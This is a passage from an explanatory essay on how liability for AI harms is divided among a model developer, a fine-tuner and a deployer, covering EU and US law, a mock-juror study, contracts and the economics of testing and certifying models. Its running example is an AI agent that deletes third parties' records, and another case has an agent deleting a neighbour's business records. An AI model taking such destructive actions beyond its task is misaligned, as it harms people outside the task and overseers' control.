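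B can avoid liability as a modifier if it proves that the damage relates to a part of the product its modification did not affect. This defence makes sense for a refurbished machine with a new motor and old brakes. It fits a language model badly, because fine-tuning on one subject can change behaviour on all the others. B's best evidence might be a rerun showing that A's model deletes just as many records without B's training.

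Either company can also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time. A company therefore cannot rely on its own failure to test or to read the research. Countries may keep or introduce rules that exclude this defence, and where they do, the directive can close a fault gap.

The directive's exclusion for non-commercial open-source software would normally cover a hobbyist who uploads a modified model, but a company that builds that model into a commercial product becomes liable for its defects. Giving software away can still be a commercial activity, so a developer that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services may be liable, though courts have yet to decide this.

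As a directive, the law needs national legislation to take effect, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally cannot invoke the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. Countries that meet the deadline will still differ, because each keeps its own standard of proof and rules on obtaining documents from third parties.

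### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, courts would have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did or failed to do. Unlike the product-liability rules, it could have helped people with purely financial losses, where national law compensates such losses. The Commission later withdrew the proposal.

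The incidents of 2026 have revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, reports that Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak, Axel Voss and other members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has replied that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Her reply does not fully answer them, because the Act aims to prevent harm and its fines do not compensate victims.

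Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that by late October the centrist parties supporting the Commission's president were divided over bringing the liability rules back. A Green member argued for the rules by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". But product liability already covers exploding chargers. New fault-based rules would matter more to the garages and clinics that lost only money, and to people harmed because C was careless with a product that had no defect.

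## How is the loss divided, and who ends up paying?

Suppose the outsiders overcome these problems of proof, and a jury finds that A, B and C were all careless and that each company's carelessness was a cause of the whole $10 million loss. The jury puts 30% of the fault on A, 50% on B and 20% on C. How much each company pays depends partly on local law and partly on contracts the companies signed long before the loss.

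### Several liability, joint and several liability, and thresholds

Under several liability, each company owes only its own share of the loss, so A owes $3 million, B $5 million and C $2 million. Under joint and several liability, the outsiders may collect the full $10 million from any one of the three, though they cannot collect it twice. The company that paid can then claim whatever it paid beyond its own share from the others, which lawyers call contribution. Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable* warns that defendants with a trivial share of the fault are often surprised to owe an entire judgment.

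*Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026), by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, counts 14 American states with several liability, seven with joint and several liability, and 29 with something in between. Many of the 29 use a threshold. A defendant is jointly liable only if it bears at least 50% of the fault in Iowa, or 60% in New Jersey. Texas exempts defendants below 51% from joint liability, according to ATRA's *Joint and Several Liability*. Illinois sets the threshold at 25% for most losses. In negligence cases, California instead applies joint liability to economic losses and several liability to harms such as pain and suffering. The middle group is loose, since it includes Colorado and Louisiana, where several liability is the normal rule.

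If all three companies can pay, the choice of rule usually makes little difference to each one's final share. Under joint and several liability, the outsiders might sue only A, because it is the richest. A would pay 10 million dollars, recover 5 million from B and 2 million from C, and be left with the same 3 million, plus the cost of recovering the money. But Alabama generally allows no contribution between wrongdoers unless a contract provides for it, so A could have to bear the full 10 million. Massachusetts divides the final cost equally regardless of fault, so each company would pay about 3.3 million.

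The rules differ much more if B is bankrupt and pays nothing.

| Rule | A pays | C pays | Outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $3m | $2m | $5m |
| Joint and several, with C repaying A only its own share | $8m | $2m | 0 |
| Joint and several, with A and C splitting B's share by fault | $6m | $4m | 0 |
| Joint and several only at 50% or more | $3m | $2m | $5m |
| Joint and several only at 25% or more, with C paying only its own share | $8m | $2m | 0 |

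In the third row, A and C divide B's 5 million in the ratio 30 to 20. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that this approach is much more common in modern American law than splitting a missing share equally. Some states that otherwise use several liability, such as Connecticut, also reallocate a share that nobody can collect.

The 50% threshold doesn't help the outsiders here, because the only company that reaches it has no money. The 25% threshold helps them, but a small difference in assigned fault can greatly change what a company pays. If the jury had assigned 24% of the fault to A and 26% to C, A would pay $2.4 million and C $7.6 million. Nobody can measure fault that precisely. In the rerun example, A's calculated share of the causal effect fell from 55% to 31% just because the expert added C's missing backup to the calculation. Each additional party at fault tends to reduce everyone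 else's percentage, so a long supply chain may have no solvent company above the threshold.

A defendant may also be able to blame somebody who is not in court. In Florida, it must identify the absent party and prove that party's fault, and the jury can then assign that party a percentage of the fault. If A could do this for the person behind an anonymous model account, the outsiders would lose that share, because Florida uses several liability.

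Courts sometimes add the percentages of two parties. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court held the employer liable for both shares, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold. If a court likewise made C answer for B's conduct, C's 20% would become 70%. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) suggests going further where several companies control an agent together, by making all of them jointly and severally liable as its principals.

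Somebody has to bear B's 50%, and although charging A for it may seem unfair, the outsiders did nothing wrong. A also chose to do business with B and could have asked about its finances or required it to buy insurance, whereas a policyholder had never heard of B. This argument is much weaker against a small data supplier that had 1% of the fault and never dealt with B, which is a reason for having some threshold.

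### What jurors do with the machine's share

These calculations start from percentages that a jury has to choose, and jurors may want to assign some of the fault to the AI itself. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when jurors can't do that, in a preregistered experiment (they published the plan before collecting data) with 199 American adults as mock jurors.

Each participant judged two of four invented cases, with a loss of 100,000 dollars in each:

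- A scammer uses a fan's cloned recordings of an influencer's voice to fake her kidnapping.
- A man with kidney disease follows an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads an unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from their shared server.

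In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI system. In the second, they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. Before the third, they learned how the law would convert their percentages into payments, and a live calculator showed those payments as they revised their answers. Some participants learned only rules under which payments change gradually. Others learned a rule under which payments can jump suddenly, such as joint and several liability, with or without a 51% threshold, or a bar on compensation for a victim who is partly to blame.

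Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Participants did so more often when the AI had contributed directly to the harm. They blamed it in 37% of answers about the deleted-records case and in under 10% of answers about the diet case.

Participants blamed the AI in 97 answers. When they could no longer do so, the victim's share, the user's share or both rose in 71 of those answers (73%). Some increase was expected because the remaining shares had to add up to 100%, but after allowing for that, 26 of 95 answers (27%) still moved extra blame to the victim or the user. One participant first put 10% on the victim, 40% on the company, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI. Without the AI, this participant put 25% on the victim, 30% on the company and 45% on the user, so the company's share fell even though it had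 built the system. In a state that deducts the victim's own share, this change would cut the compensation for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

The liability rule rarely changed a verdict. Only 10 of the 258 answers from people who had learned a rule with a jump crossed the threshold at which the payment changed, compared with 3 of 131 in the other group. Combining all the rules, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that learning about a jump made an outcome favourable to the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely. They found no clear effect for any single rule, but their estimate for the 51% threshold ranged from a decrease of 1 point to an increase of 15, so a moderate effect remains possible. One participant raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, citing an assurance about data safety that was not in the case.

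Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without tempting jurors to invent fault. That is plausible, but the participants were online volunteers with university degrees who never deliberated as a group. A more important limit for the insurance case is that one company both developed and deployed each AI system in the experiment. The experiment therefore cannot show how jurors would divide fault between A and B, or whether they would shift blame for the machine to the company that trained it or the one that deployed it.

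The researchers merged these roles because they expect companies to divide the loss among themselves by contract. This works if all the companies can pay. If liability is several and B is bankrupt, the outsiders lose 100,000 dollars for every percentage point of responsibility the jury moves from A to B.

### Cases where nobody can identify the source

All of these rules depend on the claimant proving who contributed to the harm. Courts have made a few exceptions for claimants who cannot prove this.

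In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired their shotguns toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The two were equally likely to have fired it, so he could not prove that either one had probably caused the injury. California's Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof, making each hunter liable unless he could show that the pellet was not his.

This rule would work well for two agents from different suppliers that share one login. Suppose both suppliers were careless and one of the agents deleted the records, but the log does not show which. A court could require each supplier to prove that its own agent did not do it, since the suppliers are better placed than the victim to find out. But the rule requires every possible culprit to have been careless, and courts normally expect all of them to be defendants. It does not suit A and B in the main example, where the question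 is how two known contributions combined. It also does not help much if one of the suspects is an anonymous account.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court considered DES, a drug made by about 200 companies. Many pregnant women had taken it to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters developed cancer years later. The daughters often could not discover which company had supplied their mothers. The court refused to apply *Summers* because the company responsible might not be among the defendants. Instead, it allowed a claimant who sued the makers of a substantial share of the drug to collect from each in proportion to its market share, unless a company proved that it could not have made the pills in question. A company that sold 20% of the DES and paid 20% of every claim would pay for roughly the amount of harm it had caused, even though it would pay many people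 it had never injured.

Lior argues that market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some harms may not appear for years. She adds that it would give developers a reason to keep track of their products. She acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use the doctrine outside the DES cases and that they ask whether the products were interchangeable.

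This last requirement is a serious obstacle because AI models differ greatly in how dangerous they are, whereas every company's DES had the same formula. In Moonshot's hacking test, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks and the older K3 solved 33.3%. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and criminals choose between their models at random and succeed at these two rates. The stronger model would be behind 81/(81 + 33.3), or about 71%, of the successful attacks, but market-share liability would still charge each developer half the loss. A court could adjust the shares for danger, but it would need comparable tests of every model and would have to decide whether to measure the market by downloads, customers or amount of use.

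The doctrine also addresses a different problem, which is how to divide a loss among competitors when nobody knows whose product did the harm. In the insurance case, everyone knows which model C was running, and market shares don't show how to divide the loss among a developer, its customer and its customer's customer.

### Paying by probability

A court could also apply proportional liability, making each defendant pay according to the probability that it caused the harm. In the version of the rerun example where the two flaws did not make each other worse, there was a 25% chance that B's training had made the difference and a 50% chance that A's flaw had. The outsiders would get nothing under the usual standard. Under proportional liability, B would pay them $2.5 million and A would pay them $5 million.

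This approach suits precautions that would prevent only some harms, such as the neglected safeguard that would have stopped one attack in ten. If each of ten victims could collect a tenth of their loss, the developer would pay the equivalent of one victim's full loss, which is the harm its carelessness caused.

The disadvantage is that nine victims receive money for losses the safeguard would not have prevented, while the tenth receives only a tenth of the loss the developer caused. The approach also requires a reliable probability, and experts will dispute a figure from rerunning a model in a simulator. Where the flaws made each other worse, the figures of 75% for B and 83% for A would produce payments of $15.8 million for a loss of $10 million, so the court would have to scale the payments down.

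Judges have rarely used this method. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, divided liability among employers who had exposed the same workers to asbestos, in proportion to how much each had contributed to the risk. Some of the employers no longer existed, so victims could not recover those shares. Within months, Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma, the cancer involved, by making each responsible employer liable for the full loss.

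American compensation for radiation exposure is simpler. Hilbert notes that it pays a claim once exposure is as likely as not to have caused the harm, so the claimant gets the benefit of the doubt. Under that rule, A's 50% would be just enough for full payment, but B's 25% would still bring nothing.

### The Superfund model

For supply chains with many contributors, Hilbert suggests borrowing from Superfund, the American scheme for cleaning up land contaminated by hazardous waste. He describes each contributor as liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. In practice the scheme is harsher. Current owners, those who owned the land when the waste was dumped, companies that arranged for the disposal of their waste and some transporters can be liable without fault. Courts generally hold each of them liable for the whole clean-up unless it proves a reasonable basis for separating its part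 of the harm. A company that pays too much can then seek contribution from the others.

*Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway v. United States* (2009) is an example of such proof. Two railways owned part of a contaminated site in California. The trial judge multiplied three figures: their share of the land (19%), the share of the time they had leased it to the polluter (45%), and the share of the contamination from chemicals spilled on their land (about two-thirds). This gave about 6%, which the judge raised by half to 9% to allow for error. The US Supreme Court upheld the result.

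An AI version would require A to separate its own contribution or be liable for the whole loss. A could separate its contribution if C ran two independent agents that deleted different files, because the logs would show which agent had deleted what. In the rerun example, 8 of the 11 percentage points of extra risk arose only when A's and B's flaws were both present. No measurement can assign those 8 points to one company, so A would probably be unable to separate its contribution. The outsiders could then collect from A without separating the flaws' effects, and A and B would argue about the division afterwards. The burden of separating the contributions would fall on the companies that have the weights and training records, which would give them good reason to keep both.

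But the influence of training data is much harder to measure than the area of a piece of land or the length of a lease. A strict version could also expose anyone who contributed a few files to a large dataset to liability. Congress faced a similar problem with Superfund and in 2002 exempted many contributors of very small amounts of waste. An AI scheme would need an exemption too, though a few thousand training examples can have a disproportionate effect.

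Hilbert also mentions shared funds. In the United States, a tax on every vaccine dose pays for vaccine injuries, and nuclear operators contribute to a common insurance pool. The vaccine fund makes roughly 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay the policyholders without deciding between A, B and C, but it would not settle how much each company should contribute. Hilbert sees such funds as an addition to liability based on fault.

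### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, sets a rule specifically for dividing responsibility for AI harms. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans or housing. When someone sues over such a decision under the state's discrimination laws, the court must divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The act does not create joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows. If an unlawfully rejected job applicant wins 100,000 dollars and the developer, with 40% of the fault, is bankrupt, she may therefore collect only the deployer's 60,000.

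The rule would not apply to the deleted insurance records, because nobody has alleged discrimination. If C used B's agent to screen job applicants, the rule might apply to B and C, but A could well avoid liability. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. A component maker does not count as a developer if someone builds the component into such a system without the maker's actual knowledge. A supplier of general-purpose models therefore has a reason not to ask what its customers are building.

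An earlier developer is also no longer potentially liable if an unrelated company modifies the system in a way that changes its intended or agreed use. A change in the system's behaviour alone is not enough. If B fine-tuned a hiring tool and accidentally made it biased, the original developer would remain potentially liable, because the tool would still be for hiring.

The act also voids any contract term that makes a developer or deployer pay for discrimination that resulted from the other's conduct. A developer can still rely on such a term if the deployer used the system outside its intended purpose and the developer had supplied the required documentation. Either company may buy insurance.

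The act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that the state's draft rules kept this date and gave businesses too little time (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was on hold after the AI company xAI challenged an earlier version of the law. The fault rule should matter even without action from the attorney general, since courts will apply it in lawsuits under existing discrimination laws.

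### Contracts that move the cost

Outside special rules like Colorado's, companies can largely decide by contract who bears the final cost. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's liability, and a disclaimer or cap limits what a party owes its own customer. These terms don't normally reduce what outsiders can claim, because outsiders never signed the contract.

OpenAI, in its business terms of November 2023, and Anthropic, in its commercial terms of January 2024, promised to protect paying customers against claims that the companies' services infringed intellectual property, with exceptions for customers' own modifications. Neither promised to pay if a model deleted a third party's records. Both supplied their services "as is" and generally limited what they owed a customer to the fees that customer had paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI also required customers to cover its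 losses from third-party claims about the applications they built. Both companies have since revised their terms, and large customers may negotiate their own, so a contract signed in late 2026 could differ.

Suppose A's contract with B contains terms like these and everyone can pay. The outsiders collect 3 million dollars from A, 5 million from B and 2 million from C. A then asks B to reimburse its 3 million, because the claim concerned B's application. American courts usually require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence. If the clause is clear enough, B pays 8 million and A pays nothing. If C is a large insurer and B a small supplier, C may have demanded an indemnity too. B would then pay the entire 10 million, although it had only 50% of the fault. This is an extreme case of the "squeezed middle" that A&O Shearman describes.

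A cap can have a similar effect. Suppose the outsiders instead collect all 10 million dollars from B under joint and several liability. B recovers 2 million from C and seeks 3 million from A, but A's contract with B caps its liability at the fees B paid that year, which were 200,000 dollars. If the cap covers contribution claims, which depends on its wording and the applicable law, B recovers only 200,000 from A and bears the remaining 7.8 million.

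B might accept such terms willingly, because it knows the insurance business better than A and A might charge less in return. If both companies understood the risk and could bargain freely, the price would reflect it. But B generally cannot inspect A's training or repeat its private tests, so it may agree to cover a danger it cannot estimate. A small company may also have to accept standard terms if every major developer offers similar ones.

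An indemnity protects A only to the extent that B can pay it. Suppose B has only 1 million dollars and no insurance, and several liability applies. B owes the outsiders 5 million dollars and owes A another 3 million under the indemnity. If B's creditors share its money in proportion to their claims, the outsiders receive 625,000 dollars and A receives 375,000. Without the indemnity, the outsiders would have received the full million. To avoid relying on B's own money, A could require B to carry insurance that covers the agent's mistakes. That would also protect the outsiders if the policy is large enough to pay both them and A.

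## Does weaker liability make a developer's trust judgments less accurate?

If B has indemnified A and can afford to pay, A pays little or nothing for a harm it helped to cause. The same is true when nobody can prove what A's training contributed, or when a court assigns most of the loss to someone else. If A expects any of these outcomes, it has less to lose from trusting its model too much, which could distort its judgment.

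### When certifying pays

Suppose A is deciding whether to certify its model, which here means announcing that customers can safely let it delete records without a person's approval. If A cares only about money, it certifies when

V > h × a × s × D

V is the extra profit A makes by certifying, h is the probability that certifying leads to a serious harm, and D is the size of the loss. The attribution probability, a, is the chance that someone traces the harm to A and makes A pay, and s is the share of the loss A then pays.

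Suppose V is $50 million and D, counting losses at all of A's customers, is $1 billion. Under full liability, a and s both equal 1, and A stops certifying once h passes 5%, because 5% of $1 billion is $50 million. If a is instead 0.5 and s is 0.6, A pays on average 30 cents per dollar of harm and keeps certifying until h reaches 16.7%.

If the real risk is 10%, certifying produces a gain of 50 million dollars and an expected loss of 100 million. Under the weakened liability, A expects to pay only 30 million of that loss, so it certifies for an expected net gain of 20 million, even though the expected net loss to society is 50 million.

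If A already knows that the risk is 10%, weaker liability makes its decision worse without making its belief less accurate. But it can make the belief less accurate by leading A to spend less on finding out what the risk is.

### What a test is worth

Suppose A knows only that h is either 1% or 15%, with equal odds, and that a test would reveal which. The table gives A's expected results in millions of dollars, before the cost of the test.

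| | Full liability | Weakened liability |
|---|---|---|
| Certify when h is 1% | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Certify when h is 15% | 50 − 150 = −100 | 50 − 45 = 5 |
| Best choice without the test | Don't certify: 0 | Certify: 26 |
| Best choice with the test | Certify only at 1%: 20 | Certify either way: 26 |
| Value of the test | 20 | 0 |

Under full liability, A would pay up to 20 million dollars for the test, because a good result would let it certify a model it would otherwise hold back. Under weakened liability, A certifies the model whatever the result, so it has no financial reason to run the test even if the test is free. The expected net loss to society is then 30 million dollars, because the average risk of 8% means 80 million in expected harm for a gain of 50 million. Requiring A to run the test would not change this if A could keep the result private.

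Weaker liability can make testing more valuable, though. In this example, the test is worth 20 million dollars under full liability. Its value rises as A's share of the harm falls, peaks at almost 22 million when A pays 62.5%, and then drops to nothing once A pays less than a third. At the peak, certifying without testing only just breaks even, while a good test result is worth more than under full liability because A pays for less of the remaining risk. A modest weakening might therefore do no harm to A's testing.

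The incentive to test also depends on the size of the danger. If the worse possibility were 50% instead of 15%, A would refuse to certify a model it knew to be that dangerous even under weakened liability, and the test would be worth $23.5 million. The incentive disappears when the worse possibility lies between the two limits, where A should hold the model back but weakened liability doesn't make it do so.

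Catastrophes are an exception, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that tort law gives a company no financial reason to avoid the part of a loss that exceeds its resources. A developer worth $20 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm pays at most 2 cents per dollar of harm, however strong the evidence against it.

The example assumes, among other things, that A pays damages as soon as the harm occurs, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that several years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment. At 8% interest, a dollar that A must pay in ten years costs it only 46 cents today, so the delay weakens liability further.

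V also has to equal the gain to society. If certification earns A 50 million dollars but benefits society by 150 million, A should certify up to a risk of 15%. A would stop at 5% under full liability and at 16.7% under the weakened version, which happens to be nearly right. If A instead earns its 50 million mostly by taking customers from an equally good rival, society gains much less than A does, so even full liability is too lenient.

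In the example, A pays its share of a traced harm no matter how careful it was. Economists have found that sharing a loss has quite different effects when only careless companies pay.

### When does sharing a loss weaken care?

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed people who produce something together and divide the proceeds. He found that they tend to free-ride, each doing less than would be best for the team. The mathematical reason is short, and lecture notes by Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, set it out. A member makes the right effort only if it receives the whole value of any extra output. But the members' shares of an extra dollar add up to one dollar, so two or more members can't each receive all of it. (Border warns that this simple proof covers only rules under which payments change smoothly, and goes on to prove the result without that restriction.)

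The same reasoning applies to losses. Suppose A could spend 4 million dollars on better training that would reduce expected losses by 10 million. Under strict liability with a fixed share of 30%, A would save only 3 million in damages, so it wouldn't spend the money. To give all three companies enough incentive to make such investments, each would have to bear the full cost of any harm it adds, and together they would pay up to three times the loss.

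Making each company's share of liability depend on how much it contributed helps, but a company can still pay less than the harm it adds. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, summarise their earlier work on two firms that dump waste at the same site. They assume that each extra unit of waste does more damage than the one before. Suppose the damage equals the square of the total waste, and each firm dumps 5 units. The damage is 100 and each firm pays 50. If one firm dumps a sixth unit, the damage rises by 21 to 121. That firm pays six-elevenths of the total, or 66, which is only 16 more than before. The other firm pays the remaining 5 of the increase, although it dumped no more waste. Flaws that make each other worse, like A's and B's in the rerun example, have the same effect.

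Kornhauser and Revesz describe a solution that Miceli and Segerson proposed in 1991, under which each firm pays for all the damage it adds. Together, the payments would exceed the victim's loss. In the rerun example, A would owe 83% of the loss and B 75%. Scaling these figures down to a total of 100% would reduce each company's incentive to take care.

A negligence rule can avoid the problem because a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing. Suppose B and C are careful. If A skipped its $4 million precaution, it would be the only careless company and would owe the full $10 million of extra expected loss, so A takes the precaution. William Landes and Richard Posner's *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (1980) is an early economic analysis of cases with several injurers, and Kornhauser and Revesz worked out the incentives in more detail in 1989.

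A and B also can't both profit from being careless. Suppose each skips a precaution that costs 4 million dollars and would prevent 10 million in expected losses. Together they save 8 million and owe 20 million. However the court divides the 20 million, at least one of them owes 10 million or more and would have done better to spend the 4 million. Once that company takes care, the other is the only careless one and owes the full 10 million for its own carelessness. The only stable outcome is for both to take care. This is consistent with Holmstrom, because when both are careful the victims bear the remaining harm, so the companies' shares no longer add up to the whole loss.

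This result can fail under several liability if a court assigns part of the loss to a careful company. Kornhauser and Revesz show that the victim cannot collect that part from anyone. If A is the only careless company but owes just 30% because the court counts B's and C's contributions, A again skips the precaution, which costs 4 million, because its liability is only 3 million. A jury that divides the loss purely by fault avoids this problem because it assigns nothing to a careful company.

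The negligence result also requires courts to set the standard of care correctly and identify who fell short of it. Courts are unlikely to do either soon for AI developers. If nobody knows how much testing is reasonable, A cannot be sure that testing well will avoid liability or that testing badly will lead to it. If there is only a 30% chance that anyone traces the harm to A, its expected liability falls from 10 million to 3 million.

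### Uncertain causes and insolvent partners

Under the usual standard of proof, a careless developer can pay nothing, as with the safeguard that would have stopped one attack in ten. Steven Shavell showed in 1985 that the same standard can also make a company pay too much. Suppose 6 of every 1,000 customers would lose records anyway, and company A's carelessness adds another 9. Each of the 15 victims then has a 60% chance of having been harmed by A, which is more than the 50% needed, so all 15 win and A pays for 6 losses it did not cause.

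The main economic argument for proportional liability is that it would make A pay for exactly nine. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, surveys the case for each approach. The usual standard may work especially badly in a long AI supply chain, because each additional source of risk makes it harder for the probability that any one company's fault caused the harm to exceed 50%.

Joint and several liability can make up for some of this uncertainty. In another example by Kornhauser and Revesz, a victim claims 100 dollars from two equally at-fault firms and has an even chance of winning against each. Under several liability, each firm expects to pay 25 dollars. Under joint and several liability, the victim collects the full amount by winning against either firm. If the two results are independent, the victim has a three in four chance of collecting, and each firm expects to pay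 37.50 dollars. If the victim always wins against both or neither, each firm expects to pay 25 dollars under either rule. The claims against A and B might be nearly independent if one depended on A's testing and the other on B's files. They would be correlated if both depended on an expert's view of what the agent did.

Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither joint nor several liability is always better when firms may be insolvent. If one firm has no money and the other has plenty, they find that the rich firm takes more care under joint liability, because it has to account for the whole loss. But a medium-sized firm may take less. A developer with 2 million dollars that faces a possible bill of 1.5 million has a reason to keep that bill down. If joint liability raises the bill to 5 million, the developer can still lose only its 2 million, so additional harm costs it nothing. Kornhauser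 and Revesz call this a domino effect, because one firm's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent too.

According to *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, economists generally favour joint liability where one party is well placed to monitor and control the others, such as a main contractor with its subcontractors, and proportionate liability where the parties act independently. By that standard, A should answer for more of B's conduct if B fine-tunes the model on A's servers than if B downloads published weights.

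### How a developer can rely on its fine-tuner

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer and a fine-tuner subject to safety regulation. It extends *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), which describes how the two bargain over revenue. The model covers minimum safety standards, not liability, but it shows how a duty on one company can reduce another's effort.

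In the model's simplest form, the developer first brings the technology to a safety level x, and the fine-tuner then raises it to y. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If each receives y in revenue, the developer's profit is y − x² and the fine-tuner's is y − (y − x)².

The following figures come from solving these equations with that equal split held fixed.

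| Minimum safety level | Developer's level, x | Final level, y | Developer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the fine-tuner only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 for the developer, 1.2 for the fine-tuner | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without regulation, any safety the developer adds also makes the final product safer, so it has a reason to add some. Once a rule requires the fine-tuner to reach a safety level of 0.9, the developer can save all its safety costs by adding nothing and still count on a product at 0.9. The fine-tuner then does nearly twice as much work, and customers get a less safe product than before the rule. A minimum safety level for both companies prevents this. It also makes both better off, because each can rely on the other's effort.

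Laufer and colleagues prove that the backfiring effect is common in their model. It requires only that the rule on the fine-tuner is weak, the developer would otherwise have invested in safety, and the fine-tuner was making a profit. In one simulation with three fine-tuners, a rule covering only them made two of the three products less safe. A strict enough rule on fine-tuners alone does raise safety, but the developer can still leave them nearly all of the cost.

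The model assumes that everyone can see how safe the technology is, so it cannot show directly how weaker liability affects the accuracy of a developer's claims. But some safety spending pays for finding faults. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* gives third-party safety audits as an example of what developers might cut back when rules apply to their customers. If the law leaves B to check the AI model, A may well check it less closely, and B would then start from a less reliable judgment.

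### Being careful and being right

Liability can make a developer more careful without making its published judgments more accurate, because it is triggered by harm rather than error. Suppose two developers each announce a 1% risk that their model will cause harm. One is right, but the other's real risk is 15%. There is an 84% chance that neither model causes harm (0.99 × 0.85), in which case no court compares the two estimates. There is also a small chance that only the accurate developer's model causes harm. Under strict liability, that developer then pays and the other doesn't. Under negligence law, the accurate developer's liability would depend on whether its testing was reasonable, but the other developer would still face no liability for its worse estimate until its model hurt somebody.

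Checking whether a developer's risk estimates are generally accurate requires following many of them. If they are accurate, about one in 100 certifications at a stated risk of 1% should go wrong. A lawsuit concerns a single failure and often ends without a finding on it because, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, the parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment.

Courts also rarely punish excess caution. If A believes the risk is 15% when it is 1%, and doesn't certify, society loses $40 million of benefit and no one can sue over it. A loses profit too, and under full liability that loss is also $40 million, so in this example A has a strong commercial reason to correct its mistake. That reason is much weaker if most of the benefit would have gone to other people.

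A can also sell the model while exaggerating its risks. A long list of vague warnings is easy to write and may help in court, so A has a reason to describe a 1% risk in the same words as a 15% risk. Customers then learn less from A's announcements, although nothing in them is false. Stronger liability could make this worse unless courts disregard warnings too general to act on.

Liability may be too weak to produce an honest statement of risk when honesty would reduce sales. Suppose A has privately found that the risk is 15%, and that certification would earn it 10 million dollars if it published that figure but 50 million if it claimed 1%. Under weakened liability, it expects to pay 45 million in damages either way, so it would lose 35 million by certifying honestly but make 5 million by certifying dishonestly. Full liability would make both options unprofitable. So would adding a penalty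 for the false claim itself, provided someone was likely to discover the original test result.

### When it pays not to know

That test result creates another problem, because a record of it could help victims prove that A foresaw the harm. In the case where A does not yet know whether the risk is 1% or 15%, the attribution probability under weakened liability is 0.5. Suppose it rises to 0.9 if A finds a 15% risk, records it and certifies anyway. A would then expect to pay 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.6 × $1 billion, or $81 million, and would no longer certify after a bad result.

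That is what society would want, but A can foresee it. If A tests, it has an even chance of making 47 million dollars or nothing, an average of 23.5 million. If it doesn't test, it certifies and expects to make 26 million. A would therefore pay up to 2.5 million dollars to avoid learning the result.

The law sometimes gives developers an incentive to avoid knowing about dangers. The court in *Garcia* relied on allegations about Google's internal research when it let the claim of aiding and abetting proceed, and Colorado's new act spares a component maker that doesn't actually know what its customer is building. A developer could respond by testing less, or its staff could avoid writing down what they find. Failing to record findings is less harmful than testing less, but it makes it harder for colleagues to learn about a danger and for outsiders to reconstruct what staff found.

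Courts can reverse the incentive by treating a failure to test as carelessness. Suppose the attribution probability is also 0.9 when A certifies without testing, and stays at 0.5 if A tests and gets a good result. Without the test, A expects to make only $6.8 million, so the test is worth $16.7 million. Negligence law is supposed to work this way, but a jury will usually find a memo recording a 15% risk more persuasive than an expert's account of a test that nobody ran.

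### What happened in other industries

Nobody has measured how liability affects the accuracy of AI developers' judgments, but auditors offer a fairly close comparison. They tell investors how far to rely on a company's accounts, and may have to pay if they are wrong. In the United States, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made auditors harder to sue and in many cases limited damages to the auditor's proportionate share. *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) describes the reduction in accounting firms' exposure as significant.

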